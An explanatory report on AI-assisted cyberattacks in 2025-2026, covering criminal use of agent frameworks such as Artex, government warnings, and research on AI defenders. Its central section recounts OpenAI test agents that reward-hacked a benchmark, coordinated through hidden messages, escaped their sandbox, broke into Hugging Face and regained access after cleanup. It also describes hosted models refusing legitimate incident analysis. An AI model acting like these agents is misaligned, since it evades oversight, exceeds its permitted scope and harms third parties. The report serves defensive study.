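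By September 2026 Anthropic had found this way of working among every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cyber operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and includes indicators of compromise for several of them, which answers part of the earlier criticism. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable or new, so they show what some attackers can do but not what most attackers do.

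| Attacker | Reach | Work done by agents | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected Russian espionage group | more than 20 organisations targeted | rebuilt malicious software after security products detected it; sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data | made each targeting decision and refined the agents' instructions |
| Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters | data of about 200 customers taken through one supplier | nearly all the work of taking access credentials for over 40 organisations in about 34 hours | set general goals and demanded payment |
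| Chinese-speaking group that included two students | about 50 organisations targeted | searched for flaws and collected documents while the operators were away | built the system and took part in intrusions |
| One French-speaking hacktivist | 42 organisations targeted, at least 14 entered | reconnaissance and checking of possible weaknesses | chose political targets and published personal data |
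| Russian-speaking criminal | about 30 AI companies attacked in four days | tested and exploited websites unsupervised | set the scope for each target and sought payment |

The hacktivist got into a third of the listed targets, apparently a better rate than GTG-1002, which got into a handful out of 30. The difference is weak evidence about the models, because a small political organisation is probably easier to break into than a large technology company. The fact that one person could handle 42 targets is more informative.

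Some of the intrusions were fast. One criminal linked to ShinyHunters went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Another breach took only hours from first entry to the theft of large amounts of data. The average breakout time in CrowdStrike's data is much shorter, at 29 minutes, but it measures only how long an intruder takes to reach a second machine.

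People usually kept the decisions they cared about most: whom to attack, whether the results were any good and how to make money from them. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, which had no human attacker, was an exception. Anthropic warns against treating autonomy as a measure of harm. In several of the most serious compromises, a person directed every step. Autonomy mainly affects how many victims one operator can manage and at what cost.

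Anthropic concluded that the attacks were familiar and that none depended on an entirely new technique. This is true of the types of attack, but some of the flaws were new. The Chinese-speaking group found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product and confirmed them in its own laboratory. Another of its automated searches produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The hacktivist used an undocumented flaw to enter at least four websites. Installing available patches promptly would not have closed any of these flaws, which gives some support to those who doubt that basic security will be enough.

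The attackers used Anthropic's more widely available models, Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, for these operations, and none used its strongest class. This suggests that criminals can carry out attacks of this kind without the newest systems.

Several attackers also avoided paying for models by using stolen keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. The hacktivist ran the campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys, and one of the ShinyHunters affiliates used a victim's key for about three weeks. The developer's records show such activity under the key owner's name.

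### Artex and the European Commission

GTG-1002 had to build its own framework, but from the summer of 2026 attackers could download one called Artex. Its Chinese developer had released it as penetration-testing software, and it works with hosted or open-weight models. The developer removed it in October after its misuse became public, but copies and a commercial version remained available.

On 13 November the FBI warned that criminals and state-backed groups were using Artex against governments and companies worldwide. Some intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in less than three hours, though the agency gave no average (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*). The FBI also warned that people with minimal technical skill could now attack several complex targets at once.

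Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reproduces part of the alert, in which the FBI traces malicious use of Artex back to at least August. Attacks on South Korean financial institutions exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. An attack on a cloud backup service led to attempted sign-ins at more than 2,250 organisations that used it. The FBI did not say how many of these attempts succeeded.

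The FBI found that attackers mostly ran Artex with Chinese models, particularly low-cost ones from DeepSeek. Amazon published its own investigation the same day, describing one operation in which attackers used stolen keys to pay for the model's work and then had the model look for more keys. Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, wrote that such frameworks now supported sustained attacks "with minimal human intervention" (Greig).

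The European Commission, the executive arm of the European Union, noticed the first signs of an intrusion on 22 October but confirmed the attack only on 19 November, after the news outlet Politico reported it. Deccan Chronicle's *AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official Confirms* (2026) notes that the EU had never before reported a cyberattack that used an AI tool.

The disruption reportedly lasted more than 10 days and affected payroll, leave requests, medical reimbursements and translation. The Commission caused part of it by taking several services offline as a precaution (Martin (2026), in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*), which fits Chismon's point that defence can be as disruptive as an attack. The Commission found no evidence of a data breach affecting its staff broadly and knew of no ransom demand, but it notified some affected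 individuals.

The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, called the attack an "AI-generated cyber campaign" but did not name the tool. According to The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems* (2026), the link to Artex comes from an unnamed EU official, who told Politico that CERT-EU, the EU institutions' cybersecurity service, had identified it. The Commission has not explained how the intruders got in, how quickly they moved or what they wanted, so there is almost no basis for estimating how much of the attack a model carried out.

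Events can also seem connected only because they happen at the same time. The FBI issued its warning during a series of technology outages in America, but *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) found no evidence linking any of them to the tool.

### The NCSC's "marked rise"

The NCSC published its own findings on 24 November in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), whose title gives the main conclusion. The agency had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, with organisations in several sectors reporting incidents. It named six frameworks, of which Artex was receiving the most attention, but expected particular tools to come and go.

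The agents exploited no new weaknesses, and their tools gave them nothing a typical attacker lacked. The NCSC said the frameworks' advantages were that they worked faster than people, searched exhaustively, learned immediately from failures and cost little to run at scale. An agent also keeps checking dull systems where a person might give up. The NCSC attributed the low cost largely to freely available frameworks combined with either cheap open models or access to hosted models through illegal resellers (Martin).

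The frameworks were noisy, which made their activity easy to detect. The NCSC warned that future frameworks might be harder to detect if they were designed for stealth. The Russian group in Anthropic's report had already automated part of evading detection by having agents rebuild malware until security products no longer recognised it. Noise also shortens only D, the time to detection. The FBI observed that Artex makes so many attempts that it will trigger alarms, but works so fast that defenders struggle to keep up.

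Martin reports no figure for the rise, and its size is unknown, but a real increase is by far the most likely explanation. Three separate sources (the NCSC, the FBI and Amazon) described active campaigns within two weeks, and a free framework had appeared shortly before. Some of the rise may still come from better recognition, since noisy attacks are the easiest to identify as AI-assisted and investigators had learnt by autumn what Artex looks like.

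The FBI widened its warning on 5 December with *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), which describes Artex as one example of a broader shift towards largely automated attacks and adds law enforcement to the list of targets. Although the title refers to "super intelligence", the notice describes the same kind of agentic framework as before. It names no victims and gives no count of incidents, as ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) points out. Earlier that week, CISA said it had responded to incidents at federal, state, local and critical infrastructure organisations.

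### What victims, governments and developers can see

The accounts differ partly because their authors observe different parts of an attack.

| Observer | Can see | Usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | activity on its own systems and the damage | whether a person or an agent chose each step; the intruder's other victims |
| Government agency | reports from many victims and some of the attackers' servers | incidents that nobody reports or recognises |
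| Developer of a hosted model | the attacker's instructions and the model's actions | work done with other companies' models; much of the later harm |
| Developer of an open-weight model | little or nothing once someone runs a downloaded copy | almost the whole attack |

Victims have to infer the use of AI from clues such as speed, repetition and traces of a known framework. They also have reasons to keep quiet. Regnier defended the Commission's four-week silence by saying that publicising defensive measures could make them less effective. That may be true, but silence also delays what other organisations can learn.

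Model developers have the best evidence of how attackers divide work between people and models. Anthropic could estimate that division in GTG-1002 because both the instructions and the agent's actions passed through its systems. But Anthropic sees only how Claude is used, and Artex's users mostly prefer Chinese models, so the most detailed evidence covers a share of attacks that may be shrinking. Anthropic thought the GTG-1002 case probably reflected behaviour across frontier models, but its own data can't confirm that.

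Quiet attacks are probably the largest gap in the record. In an example with invented figures, 60 of 100 AI-assisted intrusions are noisy and 40 are quiet. If investigators recognise 80% of the noisy ones as AI-assisted but only 10% of the quiet ones, the record will contain 48 noisy cases and four quiet ones. An analyst would conclude that 92% of AI-assisted attacks are noisy, although the true share is 60%. The record overstates the noisy share whenever investigators recognise noisy attacks more often than quiet ones. The NCSC found the activity easy to detect, but that finding covers only attacks that somebody detected.

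The same problem affects its finding that attackers exploit only familiar weaknesses. Investigators can easily explain how an agent got in if it used a forgotten key, but if it used an unknown flaw, they may never find out how it got in, or may not notice the intrusion at all.

The record also contains few failed attacks. Anthropic could count the organisations that GTG-1002 failed to enter because it saw the attempts, but an organisation that blocks an agent rarely reports it. Nobody can calculate how often agents succeed without knowing about those failed attempts. The share of attacks that models carry out is also unknown, because there is no count of all intrusions, with and without AI.

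Matching a developer's record of an agent's actions with the victim's logs would show whether a person or the agent made each decision, and what resulted. Anthropic notified affected organisations in 2025, so both records may exist for some of those intrusions. But it did not name the organisations, so outsiders cannot match the records.

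## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a test of their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. Nobody had told them to attack a real company. OpenAI and Hugging Face compared their records of the intrusion. Rob T. Lee co-wrote an outside post-mortem that calls it the first publicly documented case of a fully autonomous attack, as he explained for SANS, an organisation that trains security staff.

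### The test and what the agents wanted

The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can turn a reported flaw into a working exploit. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and three other institutions designed it, according to Willison (2026). In each task, the agent must retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that it had trained to persist with hard problems and to work with other agents. To measure the most these models could do, OpenAI reduced their refusals and switched off the safety classifiers it uses for customers.

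OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and ExploitGym's creators had said that some might be impossible. The agents rarely gave up on these tasks. They were supposed to work separately but had found a way to leave messages for one another, and 93% of the tasks they discussed in those messages were among the 198. Some agents then broke out of the test environment and searched the internet for the answers, which they guessed Hugging Face might host.

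OpenAI calls this reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the test's designers did not intend. In this case it did not raise the score. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most agents already had the correct flags because they had found an easier way to cheat. But some had read the published description of the test and expected the grader to check how they had obtained the flag, which OpenAI's own version did not do. Many agents were therefore still attacking Hugging Face days after they had the correct flags.

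OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the messages, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about activity in the research network, but the on-call staff let the test continue. A week later the agents caused an outage by overloading an internal service, and investigators found that the agents had taken it over. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem before it resumed work. The tests restarted on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. The leaders who handled the outage had not realised that the agents were coordinating, so they repaired the service without addressing the coordination.

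### From 9 to 13 July

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, before anyone knew whose models were responsible. It described an agent moving through internal systems "over a weekend", so SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* placed the attack on the weekend of 11 July. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) corrected the timeline on 27 July. The company had by then recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, which ran from 02:28 UTC on Thursday 9 July to 14:14 on Monday 13 July. The campaign lasted about four and a half days, including preparation that the first account had left out. The agents spent roughly two and a half of those days inside the company's systems, close to the weekend first reported.

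noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the number of recovered actions for each day.

| Date | Recovered actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | leaving the test environment and setting up a base on servers outside both companies |
| 10 July | 1,135 | reconnaissance |
| 11 July | 7,677 | entering production systems and gaining administrator rights |
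| 12 July | 3,892 | lateral movement with stolen credentials; copying test material |
| 13 July | 1,130 | removing data and trying to keep access, until Hugging Face cut the connection |

About 28% of these 17,600 actions came before the agents entered the production systems, so Hugging Face's own monitoring could not have caught all of them. Once inside, the agents went from running code on one machine to administrator-level control in several groups of machines in under 13 hours, according to OpenAI. On the evening of 11 July, one stolen credential gave them full rights in several of these groups at once, because someone had mistakenly given a shared account far too many permissions.

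The agents ran code on 41 of the servers that process datasets. They collected credentials for cloud services, the internal network and the staff messaging system, and downloaded four private code repositories. The only customer content they accessed was a set of solutions to ExploitGym and a related benchmark, CyberGym, stored in five datasets. They also read some technical records of users' searches. Hugging Face found no effect on any other customer-facing models, datasets, applications or packages, and it had already checked that its published software was clean.

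The agents could have done more damage, because they had gained the ability to change Hugging Face's private code. OpenAI reports that on 13 July one agent altered a private repository and proposed the change as a draft, but nobody merged it and the draft was later deleted. This does not quite match noze's report that Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised changes to its code. Perhaps the review covered only what remained after the draft was deleted.

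*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* lists later corrections to the length of the campaign and the description of the datasets. On 30 July Hugging Face also clarified that ExploitGym's maintainers had no connection to the outside servers the agents had used as a base. An unknown third party had set up the software on those servers and labelled it CyberGym.

Hugging Face's reports described "an autonomous AI agent", but a review by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that roughly 700 agents had attacked the company directly. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

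OpenAI quotes one agent that read the messages, judged the attack "clearly unethical" and declined to take part. A second agent noted that it should not harm real systems, but went ahead when another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. In a group this large, refusals by some agents did not stop the attack because others continued it.

### How Hugging Face noticed and stopped the agents

Hugging Face uses a language model to separate real warnings from everyday noise in its security records. The company says it detected the intrusion when this system linked several signals. The system only reads records, so Chismon's worry about botched defensive actions doesn't apply to it.

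But the warning came late. According to noze, several monitoring tools produced signals during the attack, but the alerts were rated too low in severity and the signals were not linked while the agents were spreading. Lee adds that each of the agents' probes looked too minor on its own to be escalated. These accounts are compatible with the company's first one if the model eventually linked the signals but nobody received an urgent alert in time.

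The agents entered on a Saturday, which may have slowed the response. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day. It does not say how much the weekend delayed its response, but the change suggests that a person had to see the alert before any response began, as in Schwartau's network example.

The defence failed by the condition D + I + C < G, because agents had copied private test material by 12 July and Hugging Face did not cut them off until the next day. Containment was still worthwhile because the agents held credentials for many internal services, and those working on the mistaken assumption that they needed more evidence for the grader had no reason to stop. Two and a half days is short compared with Mandiant's median dwell time of 14 days, although 700 agents trying thousands of things should be easier to notice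 than one careful intruder.

After the attack, Hugging Face closed the flaws that the agents had used to enter, replaced the affected credentials and rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies, including the compromised machines. Lee explains that the agents had left behind benchmark code that looked like rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. The responders could not tell the two apart, so rebuilding was safer than trying to prove each machine was clean.

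### The blocked investigation

The team used analysis agents to work through more than 17,000 recorded events and find out what the intruding agents had touched. The analysis agents reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from distractions. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days, but gives no timings. The estimate probably refers to a first reconstruction, because the detailed timeline came out two weeks after the intrusion and still needed corrections.

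The agents had disguised much of their traffic. According to noze, an ordinary search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen credentials that the team recovered after decoding the traffic. Any credential the team missed might have let an intruder back in, so a quick but shallow investigation could have left Hugging Face exposed.

The team had first tried hosted frontier models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands and malicious code. Fortune (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused a large part of the work. Hugging Face then used its own machines to run GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, in a version compressed to use less memory. GLM-5.2 decoded most of the disguised material. Running the model locally also kept the attack data, including credentials, inside the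 company.

According to Hugging Face, GLM-5.2 analysed what had happened, while the security team cut off the agents' access. Some coverage overstated the model's role. The headline of Shen (2026), *China's Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue*, credits it with containing the attack.

Nobody has published how long the refusals delayed the analysis. Hugging Face has not said how many requests the hosted models blocked, how long the team kept trying, or how long it took to set up GLM-5.2. The comparison of hours with days doesn't measure this delay, because it estimates the benefit of using AI for the analysis at all. If the model was already installed, switching to it might have taken minutes, but choosing, downloading and testing one during an emergency could have taken most of a day.

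It is also unclear whether the refusals gave the agents any extra time. Hugging Face retrieved some of the logs from the agents' outside base while it was stopping the intrusion, so the analysis of those logs, at least, came too late to speed up containment. The refusals may therefore have delayed the company's understanding of the damage more than they delayed containment. That delay would still matter to customers waiting to hear whether an intruder had read their data.

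Hugging Face advised defenders to prepare before an incident by choosing and testing a capable model they can run themselves, but added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures" on hosted models. Verified access might also have avoided the problem. OpenAI added Hugging Face to Trusted Access for Cyber only after the intrusion, so the incident did not test how well the scheme works in an emergency.

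### How OpenAI found out and what it changed

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know its agents were inside Hugging Face. On 17 July, after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data had been affected. Two days later, an alarm went off about unusual activity in OpenAI's research network. Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored outside OpenAI, and warned Hugging Face on 20 July. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, which helped both companies see that they were investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July, eight days after the attack ended.

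Also on 19 July, in a separate test run, agents from a different internal model found keys and other material that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access to an OpenAI system. OpenAI had also cleaned up after the outage in early July, but agents had found another route within days. Removing the agents once was not enough while new ones kept starting with the same goal and could reuse what earlier ones had left.

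OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym tests on 20 July and ended all training and use of the research model on 25 July. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. On 23 July two representatives, a Democrat and a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in Congress, which named the incident as an example of the danger, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

Inadequate monitoring was part of the failure. OpenAI already had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but had not run it on these tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because many agents described their plans openly, but OpenAI had improved the software with this incident in mind, so the result may overstate its effectiveness. Someone would also have had to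 act on the alert, and in June the on-call staff had let the test continue after receiving an alert.

OpenAI has since addressed that problem too. When its most severe alerts go off, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the usual burden of proof. The rule suits a research test, where a mistaken pause wastes some time and computing power. Hugging Face would have found it harder to adopt for its whole platform, which customers depend on.

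### What one case can show about other attacks

The case is strong evidence that agents can carry out a long intrusion in a real production network without a person directing the steps. The agents in AISI's cyber ranges had faced no security team, and people had made the main decisions in the GTG-1002 campaign. At Hugging Face, the agents chose the target themselves and kept going for days against a company that had working security tools. They found another channel when one stopped working, and they rebuilt their tools each time a short-lived test environment reset.

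The evidence is unusually good because two companies with different interests agree on the main events, but it isn't fully independent. According to Fortune, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to review only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their review therefore did not cover the warnings in May and June, which the public knows about mainly from OpenAI's own account.

The size of the attack makes it harder to generalise from. Hundreds of agents shared credentials and techniques, and OpenAI had let some of them reason for far longer than its customers can. Sharing also helped the weaker model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It failed every attempt at Zero Energy, but at Hugging Face one of its agents reproduced an exploit that another model's agent had developed, and another used a credential from the shared messages to read protected data. A criminal with one agent and a small budget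 might not get nearly as far. Nobody has published how much computing power the attack used, so it is hard to say who could afford to repeat it.

The missing safeguards also matter, though more for accidental intrusions than for deliberate attacks. In tests after the incident, OpenAI found that its models could be more than 100 times less likely to break into systems outside their task when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT. This suggests that an ordinary customer's agent is much less likely to do the same thing by accident. The result is weaker evidence about deliberate attackers, who can write their own instructions and will try to get round a provider's classifiers or switch to an open-weight model. OpenAI expects open-weight models to reach comparable abilities soon.

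The agents also behaved differently from ordinary criminals. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, told Fortune that the agent "wasn’t trying to break things" and acted somewhat cautiously. Its goal was to get test answers, so it had no reason to demand a ransom or sell customers' data. A criminal with the same access could have done much more harm, but would also have had a reason to act less conspicuously and leave sooner, which might have given the defenders fewer signals to link.

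Security specialists disagree about how much the incident shows about AI. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, attributes it to a failure of ordinary security at OpenAI, which ran models trained to attack software in an environment that was not built to hold hostile code. Hugging Face accepts that a capable human could have exploited the same weaknesses in its own systems, including overly broad access and long-lived credentials. Several of the flaws were zero-days, so installing every available patch would not have kept the agents out, but stricter account permissions might have kept them from spreading so far.

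This partly supports the NCSC's emphasis on basic security, but the scale of the attack also mattered. Most of the 17,600 actions failed, but the agents could keep trying thousands of times until a few successes formed a route. Hugging Face concludes that attacks at this speed make ordinary weaknesses "more expensive for defenders". The failures also made the successful steps harder to find, because responders had to search through all the actions.

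The defence may be harder to copy than the attack. Hugging Face employs AI specialists and already used a language model to sort its alerts. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face defends agentic AI attack with Z.ai's GLM 5.2* notes that the company also had its own hardware for running GLM-5.2. It obtained some of the agents' own logs too, which few victims see. A commenter on the company's disclosure asked whether a much smaller model would be good enough for organisations without such hardware. Another replied that four small desktop AI computers could run GLM-5.2, but neither had tested it on an attack like this one. A council without these resources could have faced the same refusals and had no other model to use.

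## Can defenders detect and contain an intrusion in time?

Hugging Face already had a model sorting its security alerts, but the company still took two and a half days to cut off the intruding agents. A model can speed up one part of a response while the whole response stays too slow. Studies from 2025 and 2026 measure several parts of the response separately, and a few test defending agents against attacking ones.

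### From an alarm to a containment action

Suppose an employee's account triggers an alert by accessing a file server at two in the morning. A model doing triage searches the logs to see what else the account did, where it usually signs in from and whether other alerts involve the same machine. It then closes the alert or passes it to an analyst. The next step is to link the alert to other events, such as an unfamiliar program that started on the employee's laptop an hour earlier and looked harmless by itself. The model can arrange the linked events into a timeline of how the intruder got in, which machines they reached and which passwords they may have. It can then use the timeline to propose containment measures, such as isolating the laptop and disabling the account. An agent can also carry out these measures if the organisation allows it.

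In the condition D + I + C < G, triage and linking mostly shorten D, the timeline shortens I, and automatic action shortens C. Mistakes carry over from one step to the next. If the model wrongly closes the first alert, nobody investigates, and D keeps growing until the intruder sets off another alert.

Defenders don't always need a language model to link activity across systems. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) simulated a large company's systems, based on what Google has published about its own. With a limit of ten false alarms a day, ordinary software found 81% of the attacks that crossed several systems when it followed the connections between people, devices and services, compared with 62% when it didn't.

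Elastic, which sells security software, uses language models for the same job. It recreated the Hugging Face intrusion from public reports and mock data and ran it through its product, which linked the alerts into one attack chain. The test shows the feature can work, but Elastic knew the answer in advance, so it doesn't show how often the product would succeed on a real company's logs.

### How accurately models sort alerts

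Security teams receive tens of thousands of alerts a day, few of them from real attacks, according to *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025). Some results suggest that models can already handle this load. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 classified 98 of 100 alerts correctly in one dataset. In a second, it recognised all 30 false alarms and four of the five real attacks. But the test gives the model a selected recording of network traffic with each alert, whereas an analyst has to decide where to look.

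Models did much worse when they had to find the evidence themselves. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) replayed four days of recorded logs that contained a known attack. GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, investigated 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from the attack. It wrongly dismissed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts, depending on which of five common ways of organising an agent's reasoning the researchers used.

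Asking the model to check its own work made its decisions worse. In one design, the review corrected 25 wrong decisions but changed 132 right ones to wrong. The agents also tended to treat an empty search as evidence that the activity was harmless. One design dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned nothing, but only 30.3% when at least one search returned records.

Tsegai and colleagues then divided the work among three agents. The first gathers evidence and commits to a conclusion, the second looks for gaps in it, and the third decides whether to close or escalate the alert, with a stricter standard for closing. With the same underlying model, this design missed only 3.1% of attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. Each alert took 12.7 seconds and cost about 11 cents. Qwen3.5 9B, a small open-weight model, did equally well on a sample of 300 alerts, so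 an organisation may not need a hosted frontier model for this task.

The evidence is thinner for later stages of an intrusion. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from an outsider scanning websites for weaknesses. Only two came from someone gaining privileges, and the improved design missed one of them. In a second scenario, which included password cracking and data theft, the improved design caught 19 of 20 attack alerts.

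Defenders can miss an alert and still catch the intrusion, because most intruders set off several. If a model wrongly dismissed 40% of attack alerts at random, it would dismiss all five alerts from the same intruder only about 1% of the time. But real errors are less random. In the same study, all five original designs missed the same 26 alerts.

Canale counted whole attacks instead. A model allowed to close alerts without restriction removed 90% of the false alarms, but it also left analysts with no alert for 31% to 44% of the attacks it saw. That share rose when the attacker planted innocent explanations in text the model would read.

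Fixed rules about which alerts the model may close helped a great deal. When the riskiest alerts went straight to analysts, Gemini 4 missed none of the 25 attacks left to its judgement in three simulated worlds, and four in three new ones. But the complete system found only 61% of all attacks in the first three worlds and 57% in the new ones, and only 17% of attacks of types for which nobody had tuned it. Most of the failures therefore happened before anything reached the model. On real login records, Canale's systems found the simulated attackers only once within the limit of ten false alarms a day.

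Triage took 0.9 to 6 seconds per alert in these simulations, so computing speed hardly matters at this step. Analysts' attention matters much more. When Canale made the simulated company ten times larger but kept the limit on false alarms, the share of attacks found fell by half.

### Reconstructing what the intruder did

Once analysts detect an intruder, they need to find out how far the intrusion has spread. *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs 56 attacks from published reports and hides them among 16.4 million log records. An agent receives three leads, only one of them from the attack, and has to write a report that cites the records behind each finding. A finding often needs more than one record. For example, a record may show that a program created a suspicious file but identify the program only by a number, which the agent has to look up in another record.

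Eleven models took the main test, which used ten of the attacks. On average, they retrieved enough evidence to establish 44.3% of the attacker's actions that the logs could prove, but their reports cited enough for only 25.0%. Leaving out actions they had already found proof of is a serious weakness if analysts use the report as a checklist for containment.

*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) found large differences between models. In one laboratory test, four of the five models scored zero at identifying lateral movement, while the fifth got a perfect score. That model was the worst at a basic classification task, where it raised false alarms on seven of 32 harmless items. The numbers are too small to rank the models, but the results suggest a team should test a model on each step it wants to automate.

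Faster analysis cannot recover events that nobody logged. Wang and colleagues removed some of the records to imitate companies that keep fewer logs or delete them sooner. When they kept logs from individual machines but removed network logs, the average share of provable actions that the reports documented fell by 1.6 percentage points. But the reports omitted 35.5% of the actions they had documented before, even though the remaining logs could still prove them. Newly documented actions offset most of this loss in the average. Some of the loss may be ordinary variation between runs, but an analyst still can't rely on getting the same account twice.

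Missing logs could also make triage less accurate. An agent that searches for records the company never kept will get an empty result, and the agents that Tsegai and colleagues first tested usually treated empty results as a reason to close the alert.

### What working security teams report

Much less evidence comes from real security teams. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research, describes a field study of 45 analysts at one organisation who sent 3,090 questions to GPT-4 over ten months. The most common use, at 31%, was to understand a computer command. Editing and writing text made up another 22%. The analysts mostly used the model to make sense of what they saw and kept the high-stakes decisions for themselves. The field study did not measure whether they worked faster or made fewer mistakes.

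The survey also lists HuntGPT, a 2023 prototype that cut investigation time by 37% in a small evaluation. Companies that sell such tools advertise much larger gains. Elastic says its own security team cut triage from 30 minutes per alert to under three. That may be true of routine alerts, but the figure comes from a vendor and covers one step of the work, and most alerts are false alarms. Hugging Face, a victim with no such product to sell, estimated that its analysis took hours instead of days, but that estimate covers one unusual incident.

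### Agents that contain an intrusion themselves

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez et al., 2026) tested attacking and defending agents against each other on the same simulated networks. The researchers work mainly for Alias Robotics and CYBER RANGES, companies that sell security agents and cyber ranges. The attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6, and the defender was either another copy of Opus or alias2-mini, a smaller model that runs on an organisation's own machines.

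| Network | Defender | Detected after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology company | none | – | 11 of 13 machines lost in 4 h 11 min |
| Technology company | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 2 hours | 6 of 13 lost; attacker won after 12 h 9 min |
| Technology company | alias2-mini | about 20 minutes | 11 of 13 lost in 4 h 45 min |
| Health provider and government agency | none | – | full takeover after about 48 hours in five sessions |
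| Health provider and government agency | Claude Opus 4.6 | 32 minutes | none lost in 6 h 53 min |
| Health provider and government agency | alias2-mini | no effective detection | none lost in 4 h 39 min |

In the fifth run the defender contained the attack after 48 minutes, far sooner than the attacker could have taken over either organisation. This is the clearest published example of an automated defence stopping an attack in time. It is less impressive in light of the last run, in which the smaller defender put its firewall rules on the wrong machine and still lost nothing, mainly because the network already had strong passwords and limits on repeated sign-in attempts.

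On the technology company's network, the smaller model detected the attacker sooner than Opus but did worse overall. Opus had already changed the passwords by the time it detected the attacker, which tripled the time the attacker needed. However, it left the factory-set passwords on the monitoring system unchanged, and the attacker found the new passwords in that system's records. The smaller model never changed the passwords, and after four hours it locked itself out of its own machine.

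*Synthetic APTs* (2026) found a similar pattern in 20 contests between agents. In the contest with the fastest detection, at eight minutes, the attacker still took over every machine. On a network whose internal divisions prevented lateral movement, defenders lost nothing whether they detected the attacker after 10 minutes or 90. Changing the default passwords on security tools made more difference than any other defensive action. The outcomes therefore depended largely on basic security measures that defenders could have taken long before the attack.

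Automated defence can help even when all it can do is block network traffic. The defending agents in *PocketAgents* (2026) were limited to that action and contained the attack in 13 of 18 usable trials. In the other five, the attacker completed its whole plan, infecting seven machines and taking four files.

All these defenders had advantages that a real team might lack. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues gave theirs a map of the network, administrator passwords and a 30-minute head start. They ran each combination in the table's defended rows once, so luck may explain some of the differences. Opus 4.6 is also a weaker attacker than the models that solved Zero Energy.

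### The harm done by a wrong shutdown

In an earlier test by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, on a network of 30 machines, the attacker captured 20 targets when nobody defended them. The most successful defenders reduced this to zero by blocking so much traffic that every server became unreachable. The scoring counted this as a complete success, although it would be an outage for a business. The result supports Chismon's worry that defensive agents could stop the company's own computers.

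False alarms make the problem worse because attacks are rare. The improved triage design of Tsegai and colleagues wrongly escalated only 12 of 1,022 harmless alerts, or about 1.2%. In an organisation with 10,000 alerts a day, ten of them from an attack, a system with the same error rates would escalate about 10 attack alerts and 117 harmless ones. If it isolated a machine after every escalation, more than 90% of the isolations would interrupt legitimate work.

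An attacker who understood the system could also set off false alarms on purpose so that the defensive response causes damage. These are good reasons to require a person's approval, but waiting for it delays the response.

### Why faster analysis may not be enough

A hypothetical example shows how much approval can matter. Suppose an intruder needs five hours to reach its goal. Detection takes one hour, investigation by people takes 24, and getting permission to disconnect the affected system takes another 12.

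| Response | Detection | Investigation | Containment | Total | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 1 h | 24 h | 12 h | 37 h | intruder wins |
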